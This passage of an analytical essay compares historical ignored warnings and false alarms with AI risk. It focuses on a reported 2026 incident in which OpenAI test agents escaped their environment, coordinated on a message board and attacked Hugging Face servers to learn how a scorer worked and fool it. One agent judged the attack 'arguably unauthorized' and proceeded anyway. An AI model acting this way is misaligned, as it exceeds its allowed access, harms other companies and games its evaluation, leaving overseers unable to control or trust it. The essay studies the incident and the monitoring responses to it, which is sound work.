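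California, which sued OpenAI in November, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Hindsight may make the attack look more foreseeable than it was, since nothing the team saw in May pointed to Hugging Face's servers in particular. But OpenAI can be criticised for resuming testing on 7 July even if no one could be expected to predict the target. It knew by then that its agents had broken through one barrier, and it needed only to ask whether they would try another.

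OpenAI has since extended its monitoring and tested the new system by replaying the recorded activity from the attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, an alert reached the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but nobody outside the company has published a check of it. The replay was also an easy test, because OpenAI had already studied the incident in detail and used that hindsight to help its monitors recognise similar behaviour in past runs.

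A real case in September is better evidence, because nobody knew about it in advance. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But a later search of old records found other unauthorised connections that the company had missed.

On 27 June an alert arrived and people read it, so faster alerts would not have fixed what went wrong. OpenAI's new response rules address that problem more directly. If responders cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff who looked for a reason to stop the test in June would now need a reason to let it continue. Copple wanted military planners to act on ambiguous warnings in much the same way.

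The rule still depends on what the responders count as a false positive. On 27 June they could have called the alert a false positive because they had traced it to an authorised test. So OpenAI also plans a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and clearer rules on who may stop a test. Under that list, the message board would have been a reason to escalate even if the scanning was not.

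False alarms may weaken these rules over time. If monitors wrongly raised a serious alert in one run out of 10,000, a million runs would produce about 100 false alarms, each of which could stop someone's work. Staff under pressure to meet a release date would have a strong incentive to find an innocent explanation within the half hour.

### When the warned party is the source of the danger

OpenAI could have prevented its agents from attacking anyone by not running the tests, whereas the United States could not call off the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, nor Israel the Egyptian attack in 1973. OpenAI also did not have to guess at a foreign leader's intentions, and pausing the tests would not have provoked an enemy.

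OpenAI also had far better access to evidence than any of the governments. The agents worked on its computers, left records there and wrote out much of their reasoning. Its staff found the message board in May and again in June, so no one can argue that OpenAI had no signal to find, as Kahn could about the codebreakers of 1941.

Despite these advantages, OpenAI had a conflict of interest. Governments that ignored warnings of invasion or disease were responsible for the people who would suffer. OpenAI would bear the cost of delaying its tests, but much of the harm from continuing them would fall on another company. A company in this position can reason correctly about its own interests and still take too much risk with other people's. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that stopping a test costs OpenAI 1 unit, and that continuing carries a 5% chance of an attack that would cost OpenAI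 10 units and other companies 40. Continuing saves OpenAI money on average, because its own expected loss is 0.5 units, but it should stop because the total expected loss is 2.5 units.

Pausing the tests would probably have done OpenAI little harm. They were interrupted for two or three days in early July, and the company evidently managed. After the attack, it shut down the whole family of research models within days and later paused other work. This suggests that the executives who wanted quick tests misjudged even the company's own interest, although they could not have known that at the time.

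The evidence was also hard to interpret because the agents were showing the abilities that the test was meant to measure. OpenAI wanted to know how good its models were at hacking, and it had trained the main research model to be persistent. When the agents kept trying and found new flaws, researchers could see this as a good result as well as a threat. Intelligence officers watching enemy troops practise an attack don't have this difficulty, because they have no reason to be pleased with the troops' progress.

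OpenAI was also the main investigator of its own conduct. Forlini reports that it asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the agents' actions but not the observation in May, the advice of 27 June or the response of 5 July. The Israeli army and Shin Bet likewise investigated their own failures of 2023, but in both American cases, 1941 and 2001, outsiders with legal powers eventually read the files. The lawsuit in California might give outsiders similar access to OpenAI's files.

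### Khlaaf's objection to the word "rogue"

Many news organisations wrote that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the phrase the day after OpenAI's first statement. Common Dreams quotes her as saying that "rogue" and "loss of human control" encourage groupthink, because many people cannot tell autonomy from a faulty reward function, the rule that scores a model's behaviour. In her view, the system was pursuing "a task it was directed and given access to do". She added that very few people understand the limits of the closed environments where companies test such systems.

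Good evidence supports her account of the cause. An engineer at Hugging Face who helped reconstruct the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, examined the test's scoring with two co-authors. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, an agent that could not solve a problem received the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Under such a rule, cheating is the better choice if it has any chance of going undetected. If a pass is worth 1 and a fail 0, an honest admission scores 0, while cheating with a 10% chance of success scores 0.1 on average.

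OpenAI had assigned the agents software problems to solve, not another company to attack. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers before they attacked Hugging Face. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. Some agents recognised the problem, and one wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed that against reaching its goal. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to get past.

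Khlaaf is therefore right that nobody needs to imagine a machine rebelling against its makers. Her objection to "loss of human control" is weaker, because agents that are only trying to score well can still act outside anyone's control. For a week after the attack, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. It then shut them down, so the loss of control was temporary, not the lasting kind that would count as an AI catastrophe.

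Her description also makes the missed warnings harder to excuse. Models that find unintended ways to score well are an old problem, which OpenAI says it has studied for about a decade. The word "rogue" suggests something new and unpredictable, much as "black swan" did when people applied it to the pandemic. A responder who expected a model to cheat would have had good reason on 27 June to read what the agents were telling one another on the message board.

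## How often disasters were preceded by ignored warnings

In every case described so far, someone had evidence of the danger before the harm occurred. But people still write about these cases partly because warnings were missed, so they cannot show how often ignored warnings precede disasters. They also cannot show how often warnings are right.

Suppose that experts issue 1,000 warnings, each about a different disaster. Ten disasters then happen, and there had been one warning of each.

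| | Disaster happened | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Someone warned | 10 | 990 |
| Nobody warned | 0 | Nobody counts these |

A journalist who investigated the ten disasters would find that an expert had predicted each one and been ignored, while an official who received all the warnings would find that only 1% came true. Both would be right, but neither could calculate the other's figure from their own.

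The share of warnings that come true also depends on what counts as one warning. If each of the ten disasters had drawn 20 of the 1,000 warnings, 200 warnings (20%) would have come true. The reports that preceded Barbarossa, which Barton Whaley listed, could likewise count as dozens of correct warnings or as one.

Even if only a small share of warnings are followed by disaster, that is not enough reason to ignore them when the loss they could avert is large compared with the burden of acting. The same is true of the change in radio traffic before an attack.

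### What accident inquiries find

The British sociologist Barry Turner looked for a common pattern in the years before disasters. His 1976 paper compared public inquiries into three disasters, and his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) covered 84 British accidents from an eleven-year period. One of the three disasters in the paper happened at Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of coal mine waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. Three years earlier, a council engineer had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school.

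Turner called the time before a disaster its "incubation period". *Barry Turner*, a 2023 retrospective, explains that during this period, events begin to conflict with what people believe about the hazards around them. People overlook or misunderstand these events, which accumulate until an incident sets off the disaster. Turner's explanations for why people miss them included rigid beliefs, neglect of outsiders' complaints, reluctance to fear the worst, and "decoy" problems that distract from bigger ones. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) likewise describes organisations that filter out or fail to recognise warning signals while problems build up.

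Turner's incubation period includes only events that people failed to notice or misunderstood, so he was not claiming that nearly all disasters follow ignored warnings. If people recognised a warning and their only fault was responding poorly, he thought the result was more likely to be an ordinary accident than a disaster. Ansell's *Disaster Incubation* repeats a summary of Turner's five reasons why organisations do not use advance information: nobody had it, people did not fully appreciate it, they did not put it together, they did not pass bad news up to senior managers, or they had no category for it. These are mostly breaks in the first three steps of the warning chain, before anyone in authority has received a warning.

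Inquiries are also a poor source for estimating rates. Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, pointed out that investigators examine systems that failed and leave out systems with the same features that did not fail.

Investigators who search backwards from a disaster are also likely to find an apparent warning. Suppose that an organisation's files contain 300 written complaints, each about a different risk, and that each has an independent 1% chance of fitting the next disaster. The chance that at least one will fit is 95%. An investigator who already knows the outcome, and so is prone to hindsight bias, may treat that complaint as a warning and never count the other 299.

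The fire that killed 31 people at King's Cross underground station in London in November 1987 shows that a disaster can have hundreds of precursors even when each one is very unlikely to become a disaster. According to SHP, a British health and safety magazine, about 800 fires had been recorded on the Underground before it, so any one fire had only about a 1 in 800 chance of becoming a disaster. London Underground could not sensibly have closed the network after each fire. But if the chances were independent, the probability of at least one disaster in 800 fires was 63%. The fires were therefore good strategic warning that a disaster was likely eventually, though poor tactical warning of when it would happen. The right response was to remove the wooden escalators and the grease and litter that collected underneath them.

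Investigators sometimes count the precursors that did not end in disaster. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Pilots had been reporting near misses with military helicopters there for more than three decades (Schulman, 2025, *If the Reagan Airport Crash Was "Waiting to Happen," Why Didn't Anyone Stop It?*). Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board reviewed records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 85 occasions, about two a month, on which a helicopter and an airliner had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Officials could have calculated this rate before the crash, when it would have been just as alarming.

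### The search for false alarms

The European Environment Agency has published two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings*, the second in 2013, on hazards to workers, public health and the environment. Asbestos is a typical case from the first volume. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type in use until 1999. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* puts deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, in the hundreds of thousands.

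These volumes show that governments can neglect good evidence for decades, but they cannot show how often this happens, because the editors looked for such cases. PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs* describes the second volume as an investigation of cases in which danger signals were ignored.

The editors knew they also needed examples of the opposite mistake, in which governments took precautions that later proved unnecessary. For the first volume, published in 2001, they asked industry representatives for such cases but received none they considered suitable. edie reports that they suggested two subjects for later study, the dumping of sewage sludge in the North Sea and the year-2000 computer fault.

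Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) made a more thorough search in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a few books and reports by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if the authorities had regulated the activity and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the suspected risk did not exist.

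Hansen and Tickner list all 88 cases, with a verdict on each, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the agency's second volume.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
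| Removing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

So only 5% of the alleged false alarms were confirmed as false alarms. Apart from saccharin, they were the American swine flu vaccination of 1976, American regulators' reluctance to permit food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a leaf blight returned. The blight did return, but it did much less damage than the year before.

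Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with hazards that governments ignored. Their evidence does not support this comparison, because they did not draw the two kinds of cases from the same set of warnings. Editors had collected the ignored hazards, and critics of regulation had collected the alleged false alarms. Nobody knows how many cases of either kind are missing.

The definition also keeps the number of false alarms low, because the reviewers did not count a case as a false alarm while experts still disagreed, and it is hard to prove that something is harmless. They note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Mobile phones are among the 32 uncertain cases, but a 2024 review commissioned by the WHO found that they probably do not cause brain cancer. If all 32 turned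 out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list.

Requiring that authorities had regulated the activity makes sense in a study of excessive regulation, but not for judging how far to trust a warning. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, so the warning of a link was wrong even though no government restricted the vaccine. Adding all 11 unregulated alarms to the 36 would bring the total to 47, or 53%. That total is too high, because one of the 11 concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women. Still, the same list can yield a share from 5% to about half, depending on how a false alarm is defined.

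Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, went further and disputed the reviewers' verdicts of "real risk". He argued that they had accepted many highly uncertain risks as real although nobody had demonstrated harm, and that they had sometimes treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values. Such criteria could make a nonexistent risk look real, which might explain why the reviewers found so few false alarms.

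His complaint seems to fit at least one of the 28 cases. In 1998 Sydney authorities told residents to boil their tap water after tests found parasites in it, but health officials saw no increase in illness. Whether this was a false alarm depends on whether "real risk" means people could have fallen ill or that some did. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that such judgements are partly subjective, and they published theirs so that others could repeat the assessment.

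The review is more convincing as a check on the critics, who had offered these 88 cases as examples of baseless or exaggerated alarm. Even if Cox's argument is right, some of the cases were sound warnings, such as those about damage to the ozone layer and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer.

### Three famous alarms

President Gerald Ford's swine flu programme responded to a false alarm, but it may still have been a reasonable decision. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and every new strain of influenza known to scientists had caused a major epidemic. Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The 1968 influenza pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented all of a similar loss, a chance of such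 a pandemic above about 3.5% was enough to justify the programme on financial grounds alone.

The programme's full cost was higher. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, the paralysing illness that led them to stop the programme, and six of the patients had died. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the compensation and legal fees probably came to as much as the federal government had spent on the programme itself. Including these costs would raise the break-even chance to about 6%, without counting the injuries.

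Officials can more fairly be criticised for hardly considering a stockpile. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but according to the minutes, the committee never really discussed this. Waiting was risky, because in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses before the main outbreaks began. But a British experiment on six volunteers soon suggested that the new virus was mild, and a stockpile would have let the government consider such evidence before vaccinating 40 million people.

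The biologist Paul Ehrlich's prediction in *The Population Bomb* (1968) is harder to defend. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes governments started. Ethiopia, Bangladesh and other places had terrible famines that decade, but nothing on that scale. New varieties of wheat and rice were already raising harvests in Asia, and India had a record wheat crop in the year the book appeared.

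Ehrlich claimed that it was too late for investment in farming or family planning to prevent mass starvation. Even if warnings like his encouraged governments to make those investments, their success counts against his forecast. To his credit, he gave a scale and a decade, so people can say with confidence that he was wrong.

Nobody can say this as confidently about the year-2000 computer fault. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs, and little went wrong on 1 January. We would expect that if the repairs had worked, but also if the danger had been small all along.

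Countries that had spent far less on repairs, such as Italy, also had few problems. This suggests that other countries spent more than they needed to, although Italy may have benefited from software that foreign suppliers had already repaired. But in Sheffield, a hospital computer with the fault miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Measuring how much the repairs achieved would have required comparing repaired and unrepaired systems of the same kind, and few organisations would have agreed to leave important systems unrepaired for the comparison.

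### Warnings that prevent their own confirmation

Because a warning that prevents a disaster looks afterwards like a false alarm, it distorts both rates, and the effect can be large.

Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, of which 20 are sound, meaning that the disaster will happen unless someone acts. Officials act on 90 warnings, including 18 of the sound ones, and their action always works. Disasters follow the two sound warnings they ignore. An inquiry correctly finds that officials ignored a sound warning before every disaster, and its readers would think that officials never listen, although they heeded 90% of the sound warnings. A sceptic correctly finds that 98 of the warnings did not come true, but this count includes the 18 disasters that officials prevented, so readers would think that 2% of warnings are right when the true figure is 20%.

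Ozone depletion may have reached the critics' list this way. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict the chemicals responsible, and the worst consequences never came. Someone who looks only at the outcome can take that as evidence that the restrictions were unnecessary.

Anyone whose prediction fails can claim, rightly or not, that the warning prevented the harm. The claim is credible only if someone can identify what people did differently and explain why it was enough. For the ozone layer, scientists can measure the decline of ozone-depleting chemicals in the atmosphere.

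### Warnings of war

The political scientist Christoph Meyer had often read after a catastrophe that leaders had disregarded good warnings. This puzzled him, according to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019). He wondered whether scholars were exaggerating the quality of the warnings and underestimating how hard it was for leaders to know whom to believe.

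In *Warning about war*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2020) examined warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. The warnings came from analysts, diplomats, journalists and charities, and the recipients included the American, British and German governments, the UN and the EU. They dispute the usual view that the main problem is leaders who lack the will to listen. They argue that whether a warning persuades anyone depends on the kind of conflict, the political situation and the relationship between the person warning and the person being warned.

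Hindsight can lead people to misidentify warnings, as a cable from Rwanda illustrates. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers there, told New York that an informant had been ordered to register the Tutsi living in the capital and suspected they were to be exterminated. The genocide began three months later, and the cable became the best-known example of an ignored warning. But its subject line was a request to protect the informant, and much of the text concerned a hidden weapons cache. Dallaire also mentioned that it might be a trap. The UN should still have taken the cable more seriously, but the message officials in New York received was less clear than later accounts suggest.

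War or mass killing followed in all four cases that Meyer and colleagues chose. Their work can help explain why only some warnings persuade people, but it cannot show how many similar warnings about other countries were not followed by war or mass killing.

Anyone counting warnings would also have to decide what each one predicted. A report that a country is "at risk of instability" could fit a coup, a riot or a bank run. A warning without a date can never be shown to be wrong. If severe pandemics have a 2% annual chance, as in the earlier calculation, someone who predicts one without saying when has an 87% chance of looking right within a century, even if they know nothing about the next pandemic in particular.

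### What a real count requires

The US National Weather Service issues each tornado warning for a stated area and period, then checks whether a tornado occurred. In recent years, roughly seven in ten warnings have been false alarms, and the service has warned of more than half of all tornadoes. It can calculate these rates because it records false alarms and has many warnings to count. Taking shelter does not stop a tornado, so forecasters can check a warning even when everyone heeds it.

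Investigators of large man-made disasters often find earlier signs of danger, and sometimes a person who had complained. Nobody has measured how often this happens in a sample of disasters chosen without regard to whether there had been a warning. Turner's 84 accidents are probably the closest to such a sample, but they came from government inquiries, and governments tend to hold inquiries into disasters they think somebody could have prevented. Many of the signs Turner found had also gone unrecognised before the accident.

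There is no defensible figure for the share of catastrophe warnings that come true. The 99% in the first example is invented, and the 5% in the review of alleged false alarms is a share of the critics' list, so neither gives the chance that a new warning is mistaken. To get a better figure, someone would have to record warnings as experts issue them, with a date and a clear description of the event, and note what people did in response. Even then, it might take decades to collect enough cases. Until then, people have to judge each warning mainly on the evidence behind it. Richard Clarke, the former White House counterterrorism coordinator, and his co-author R. P. Eddy have tried to assess that evidence with a systematic test.

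## Whether an AI catastrophe would be unpredicted or predicted and ignored

One of the warnings Clarke and Eddy tested came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has spent his career on the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In a 2017 commentary, Clarke and Eddy quote him as saying that superintelligence could be five, forty or sixty years away and that "nobody on the planet knows". He was much surer of what could follow, and feared that such a system would copy itself across the internet, take control of power grids and factories, and have no particular reason to keep people alive.

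### Kind, mechanism and time

A prediction can be right or wrong about the kind of harm, its mechanism and its timing. Yudkowsky claimed to know the kind and, in outline, the mechanism, but not the timing. The engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 identified all three. They feared that rubber seals in its booster rockets would fail in that morning's cold. Managers launched it anyway, and seven astronauts died. Israel had Hamas's attack plan more than a year before October 2023, so it knew the mechanism but not the date. Before COVID-19, experts had predicted a severe pandemic, but most planners expected influenza.

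People have publicly predicted for decades that AI could cause mass death or loss of human control, so a catastrophe of that kind could hardly be called unpredicted. But the kind of catastrophe is the easiest part to predict, and knowing it gives officials little to act on. Suppose there are ten equally likely ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, and a government can block only those it has thought of. If it has thought of three, it can remove 30% of the risk. To raise that to 40%, someone has to describe a fourth way, not just repeat the general warning.

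Knowing how a disaster would happen is often enough to prevent it, even when nobody knows when it will happen. London Underground could have replaced its wooden escalators without knowing when one would burn.

### Warnings from 1951 to 2026

The British mathematician Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 lecture that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism he called an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design better machines, which would design better ones still. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, traces today's predictions of extinction to Good and to a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and disputes each step of the argument.

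For a long time most experts who heard the warning dismissed it, largely because AI was primitive. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson remembers that around 2008 he and most of his colleagues thought such worries "comically premature", even if the danger was possible in theory (Aaronson, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post on Yudkowsky's book of the same name). In early 2017 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, told the Defense Department that claims of existential threats from AI "seem at best uninformed" (reported in MIRI 2017, a newsletter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded). JASON added that it saw no sign of a revolution in artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

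These objections were about timing. They may have been reasonable on that point, but showing that a danger is distant does not show that it is unreal. By May 2023 many of the experts had changed their minds. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated it in a speech to the European Parliament. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) mentions her speech in a review of the assumptions behind such warnings. The title of the 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" refers to a more practical question, the speed of development.

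So the general warning has passed through most of the chain. Experts have relayed it, and some powerful people have said publicly that they believe it. The date remains as uncertain as ever. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known predictions, starting with the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers hoped that a small group could make significant progress in one summer. Forecasts published in 2026 were still decades apart.

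Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Clarke and Eddy wrote in their book that most experts expected an intelligence explosion by 2040. A reviewer replied that fewer than half expected one at all, and that Clarke and Eddy might have confused it with AI reaching human level. Participants on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by examinations in mathematics, physics and computer science. A machine could pass those and still be unable to run a company or a power station.

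Better forecasting will not settle the matter soon. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasters improve by learning how their predictions turned out, but predictions about existential risk take too long to resolve. They propose also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements. This can show who understands the debate, though a group can agree and still be wrong.

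Yudkowsky concluded that people should not expect a clear signal that it is time to act. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his argument that those who wait for one will not act "until it's too late to help much, in the best case". Copple made the same criticism of war plans that wait for unambiguous warning. Both arguments have the same drawback, since acting without a signal can mean keeping up burdensome precautions for decades.

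### Clarke and Eddy's test

Clarke and Eddy named their test after Cassandra, the princess in Greek myth who foresaw disasters but whom nobody believed. Their book *Warnings* (2017) describes seven experts who correctly predicted a disaster but were ignored by officials, then examines seven people who were giving warnings at the time. They drew 24 factors from the earlier cases and sorted them into four groups. They rate each factor high, medium, low or absent, according to IBM, and call the result the "Cassandra coefficient". Clarke described the four groups in a video for Big Think, and some fit Yudkowsky's warning better than others.

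| Group | What Clarke and Eddy look for | Yudkowsky's warning |
|---|---|---|
| The person | A recognised expert who works from data, has not predicted other disasters and feels a duty to speak | He feels the duty and knows the subject, but nobody has data on a superintelligence |
| The issue | Unprecedented, very large, complex, apparently outlandish | All four |
| The decision-makers | Unclear who should act; leaders have other plans or cannot follow the science | No organisation can track every attempt to build a superintelligence |
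| The critics | They dismiss the warning without finding fault with the data | Some call it science fiction, while others dispute particular steps |

Clarke did not want to include AI at first. In another video for Big Think, he recalls telling Eddy that AI was no problem because "if a computer acts up, you can unplug it". He changed his mind when Eddy listed some of the people who were worried, including Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. None of them specialised in AI, as Clarke acknowledges, so their concern was little more than a reason to look for an expert. He also thinks films make such warnings harder to believe, because people have already seen similar plots. He asked for an examination of Yudkowsky's theory and data, even though Yudkowsky held a minority view.

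The test's basic flaw is that many of its factors help predict whether people will ignore a warning, not whether it is true. A warning that aliens will land next year would also sound outlandish, describe an unprecedented and enormous event, and be nobody's responsibility. Clarke and Eddy found these features in seven true warnings, but the features are evidence of truth only if false warnings have them less often.

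Suppose that 5% of warnings are true and that every true one has a certain feature. If 90% of the false ones have it too, finding the feature raises the chance that a warning is true from 5% to 5.5%. If only 10% of them have it, the chance rises to 34%. We cannot tell from Clarke and Eddy's seven cases whether the real share is closer to 90% or 10%. A reader commenting on *Cultivating Cassandras*, an article by Clarke in The Pennsylvania Gazette, similarly wrote that he could set up a blog for every major city, predict an extreme economic downturn in each, and be right about a few.

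Peter McCluskey, a professional investor, tried the test in Bayesian Investor's *Book review*. He began with Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, one of the seven past cases, in which Harry Markopolos had repeatedly warned American regulators. McCluskey rated the person high, the decision-makers moderate, and the warning and the critics low, so he would have given this genuine warning fairly low priority. His answer was "a firm 'maybe'" for each of the other warnings he considered, which concerned al-Qaeda's plans in the late 1990s, underdiagnosed thyroid disease, the shortage of internet addresses, and the dangers of dihydrogen monoxide (a joke name for water).

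McCluskey expected Clarke and Eddy to disagree with some of his ratings, and they might well have good reasons. But if two careful readers can rate the same warning so differently, the method is underspecified. McCluskey thinks they are better than average at choosing warnings to investigate but have not managed to explain how they do it. He says they portray Yudkowsky's concerns fairly well, except for the idea that checks and balances could restrain a superintelligence. McCluskey writes that, in Yudkowsky's scenario, this would be like mice trying to control people.

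The questions about critics are probably the most useful part. In MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke says that a real Cassandra gives the data to other experts and asks them to prove it wrong. This worked poorly for the climate scientist James Hansen. His critics told Clarke that Hansen was not using the scientific method, and Hansen replied that he would have to melt Greenland to run the experiment. Yudkowsky has the same difficulty, since a decisive test of his claim would require building the AI he fears. Critics can still examine each step of his argument, and several have done so since 2017.

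### Four views of what would happen

Leaders of several AI companies have said that they intend to build superintelligence, and some have warned that it could end human civilisation. On this evidence, a catastrophe would be predicted and ignored. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* suggests that most people are calm because they do not believe that anyone can or will build such a system, rather than because they have concluded that it would be safe. In *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety*, Cuthbertson (2025) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI defends going ahead by arguing that his company would otherwise fall behind. If he believes the warnings, the failure comes at the last step, acting on them, because acting alone would hurt his company and might help nobody.

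Cuthbertson also interviewed Mario Herger, a technology researcher who had predicted an "AI Pearl Harbor" in 2021. Herger thought it would happen because people never take such threats seriously until they occur, not because defence was impossible. Pearl Harbor is a poor example of this, since two senior officers there had taken the threat of an air raid seriously enough to describe one in writing eight months before the attack.

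Wucker has been more cautious about AI than some who borrow her term, placing it only among her "unidentified" rhinos. Monahan (2024), in *We asked the world's leading experts and employers*, calls AI "a herd of Gray Rhinos", but she means its effects on jobs. A grey rhino has to be highly probable, and nobody has established that extinction from AI is. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, argues that the case is unsettled.

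People may instead foresee the kind of catastrophe but not its mechanism. A former intelligence officer writes in The Cipher Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* that AI will be disruptive "and we don't know how". Small failures support this view. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made it look accurate in tests on old records. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases, because a useful prediction has to come before the doctor has recognised the illness. Sean McGregor, who founded a public database of AI incidents, told Cuthbertson that the causes are usually obvious only in retrospect, as with plane crashes.

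A mechanism looks more surprising when it is described in more detail. OpenAI knew that models find unintended ways to score well, so in broad terms it had foreseen what its agents did in July 2026. But there is no sign that anyone there had foreseen hundreds of agents organising through a message board. A defence against the broad mechanism, such as stopping any test in which agents leave their assigned task, would have worked even if nobody had foreseen the details.

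The best-developed argument that the warnings are largely a false alarm is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. Where mistakes are dangerous, they expect organisations to adopt AI slowly and to give a system important tasks only after it has proved itself in minor ones. If a robot told to get paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before it could threaten anyone. They regard AI that deceives its testers as an engineering problem, and note that testers can look inside the system and use other AI to help them.

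Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before more measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also warn that drastic precautions would do harm. Restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, they argue, would concentrate power and deprive defenders of tools for finding weaknesses in their own systems.

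That last argument deserves more attention than people who predict extinction usually give it, because precautions can also harm people, as the swine flu vaccinations of 1976 did. But a speculative risk can still be large. Astronomers could measure the asteroid's path years before it arrived, while nobody knows whether research on AI will give an answer in time. The essay also describes what its authors consider the median outcome, and they decline to give probabilities. Someone could accept their median and still think there was a 5% chance of catastrophe.

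Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on their expectation that danger will come mainly from the use of AI and much less from its development. They predicted that agents trained to pursue a single score would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so they caused harm before anyone had decided whether to trust them with important work. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the damage was limited and that OpenAI shut the models down, which is roughly what they would expect. This single incident weakens their account of how safe development is more than their account of how slowly organisations adopt new tools.

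People may also foresee the danger and act on it. After automated trading was thought to have contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, American regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. State legislators in the United States introduced about 700 bills on AI in 2024 and passed dozens, and the European Union has strict rules for high-risk uses. Tests for deception are already a standard part of evaluating powerful models. A long record of ordinary regulation supports this view, but most of that record comes from accidents that killed few people at a time and left regulators free to try again. The countries that looked best prepared on paper before COVID-19 also had plans, laws and laboratories, which did not guarantee a good response.

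If precautions work, outsiders may be unable to tell a prevented catastrophe from a false alarm, as with the year-2000 computer bug. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on both low danger and working precautions, since they think the danger is small partly because people will keep correcting minor failures.

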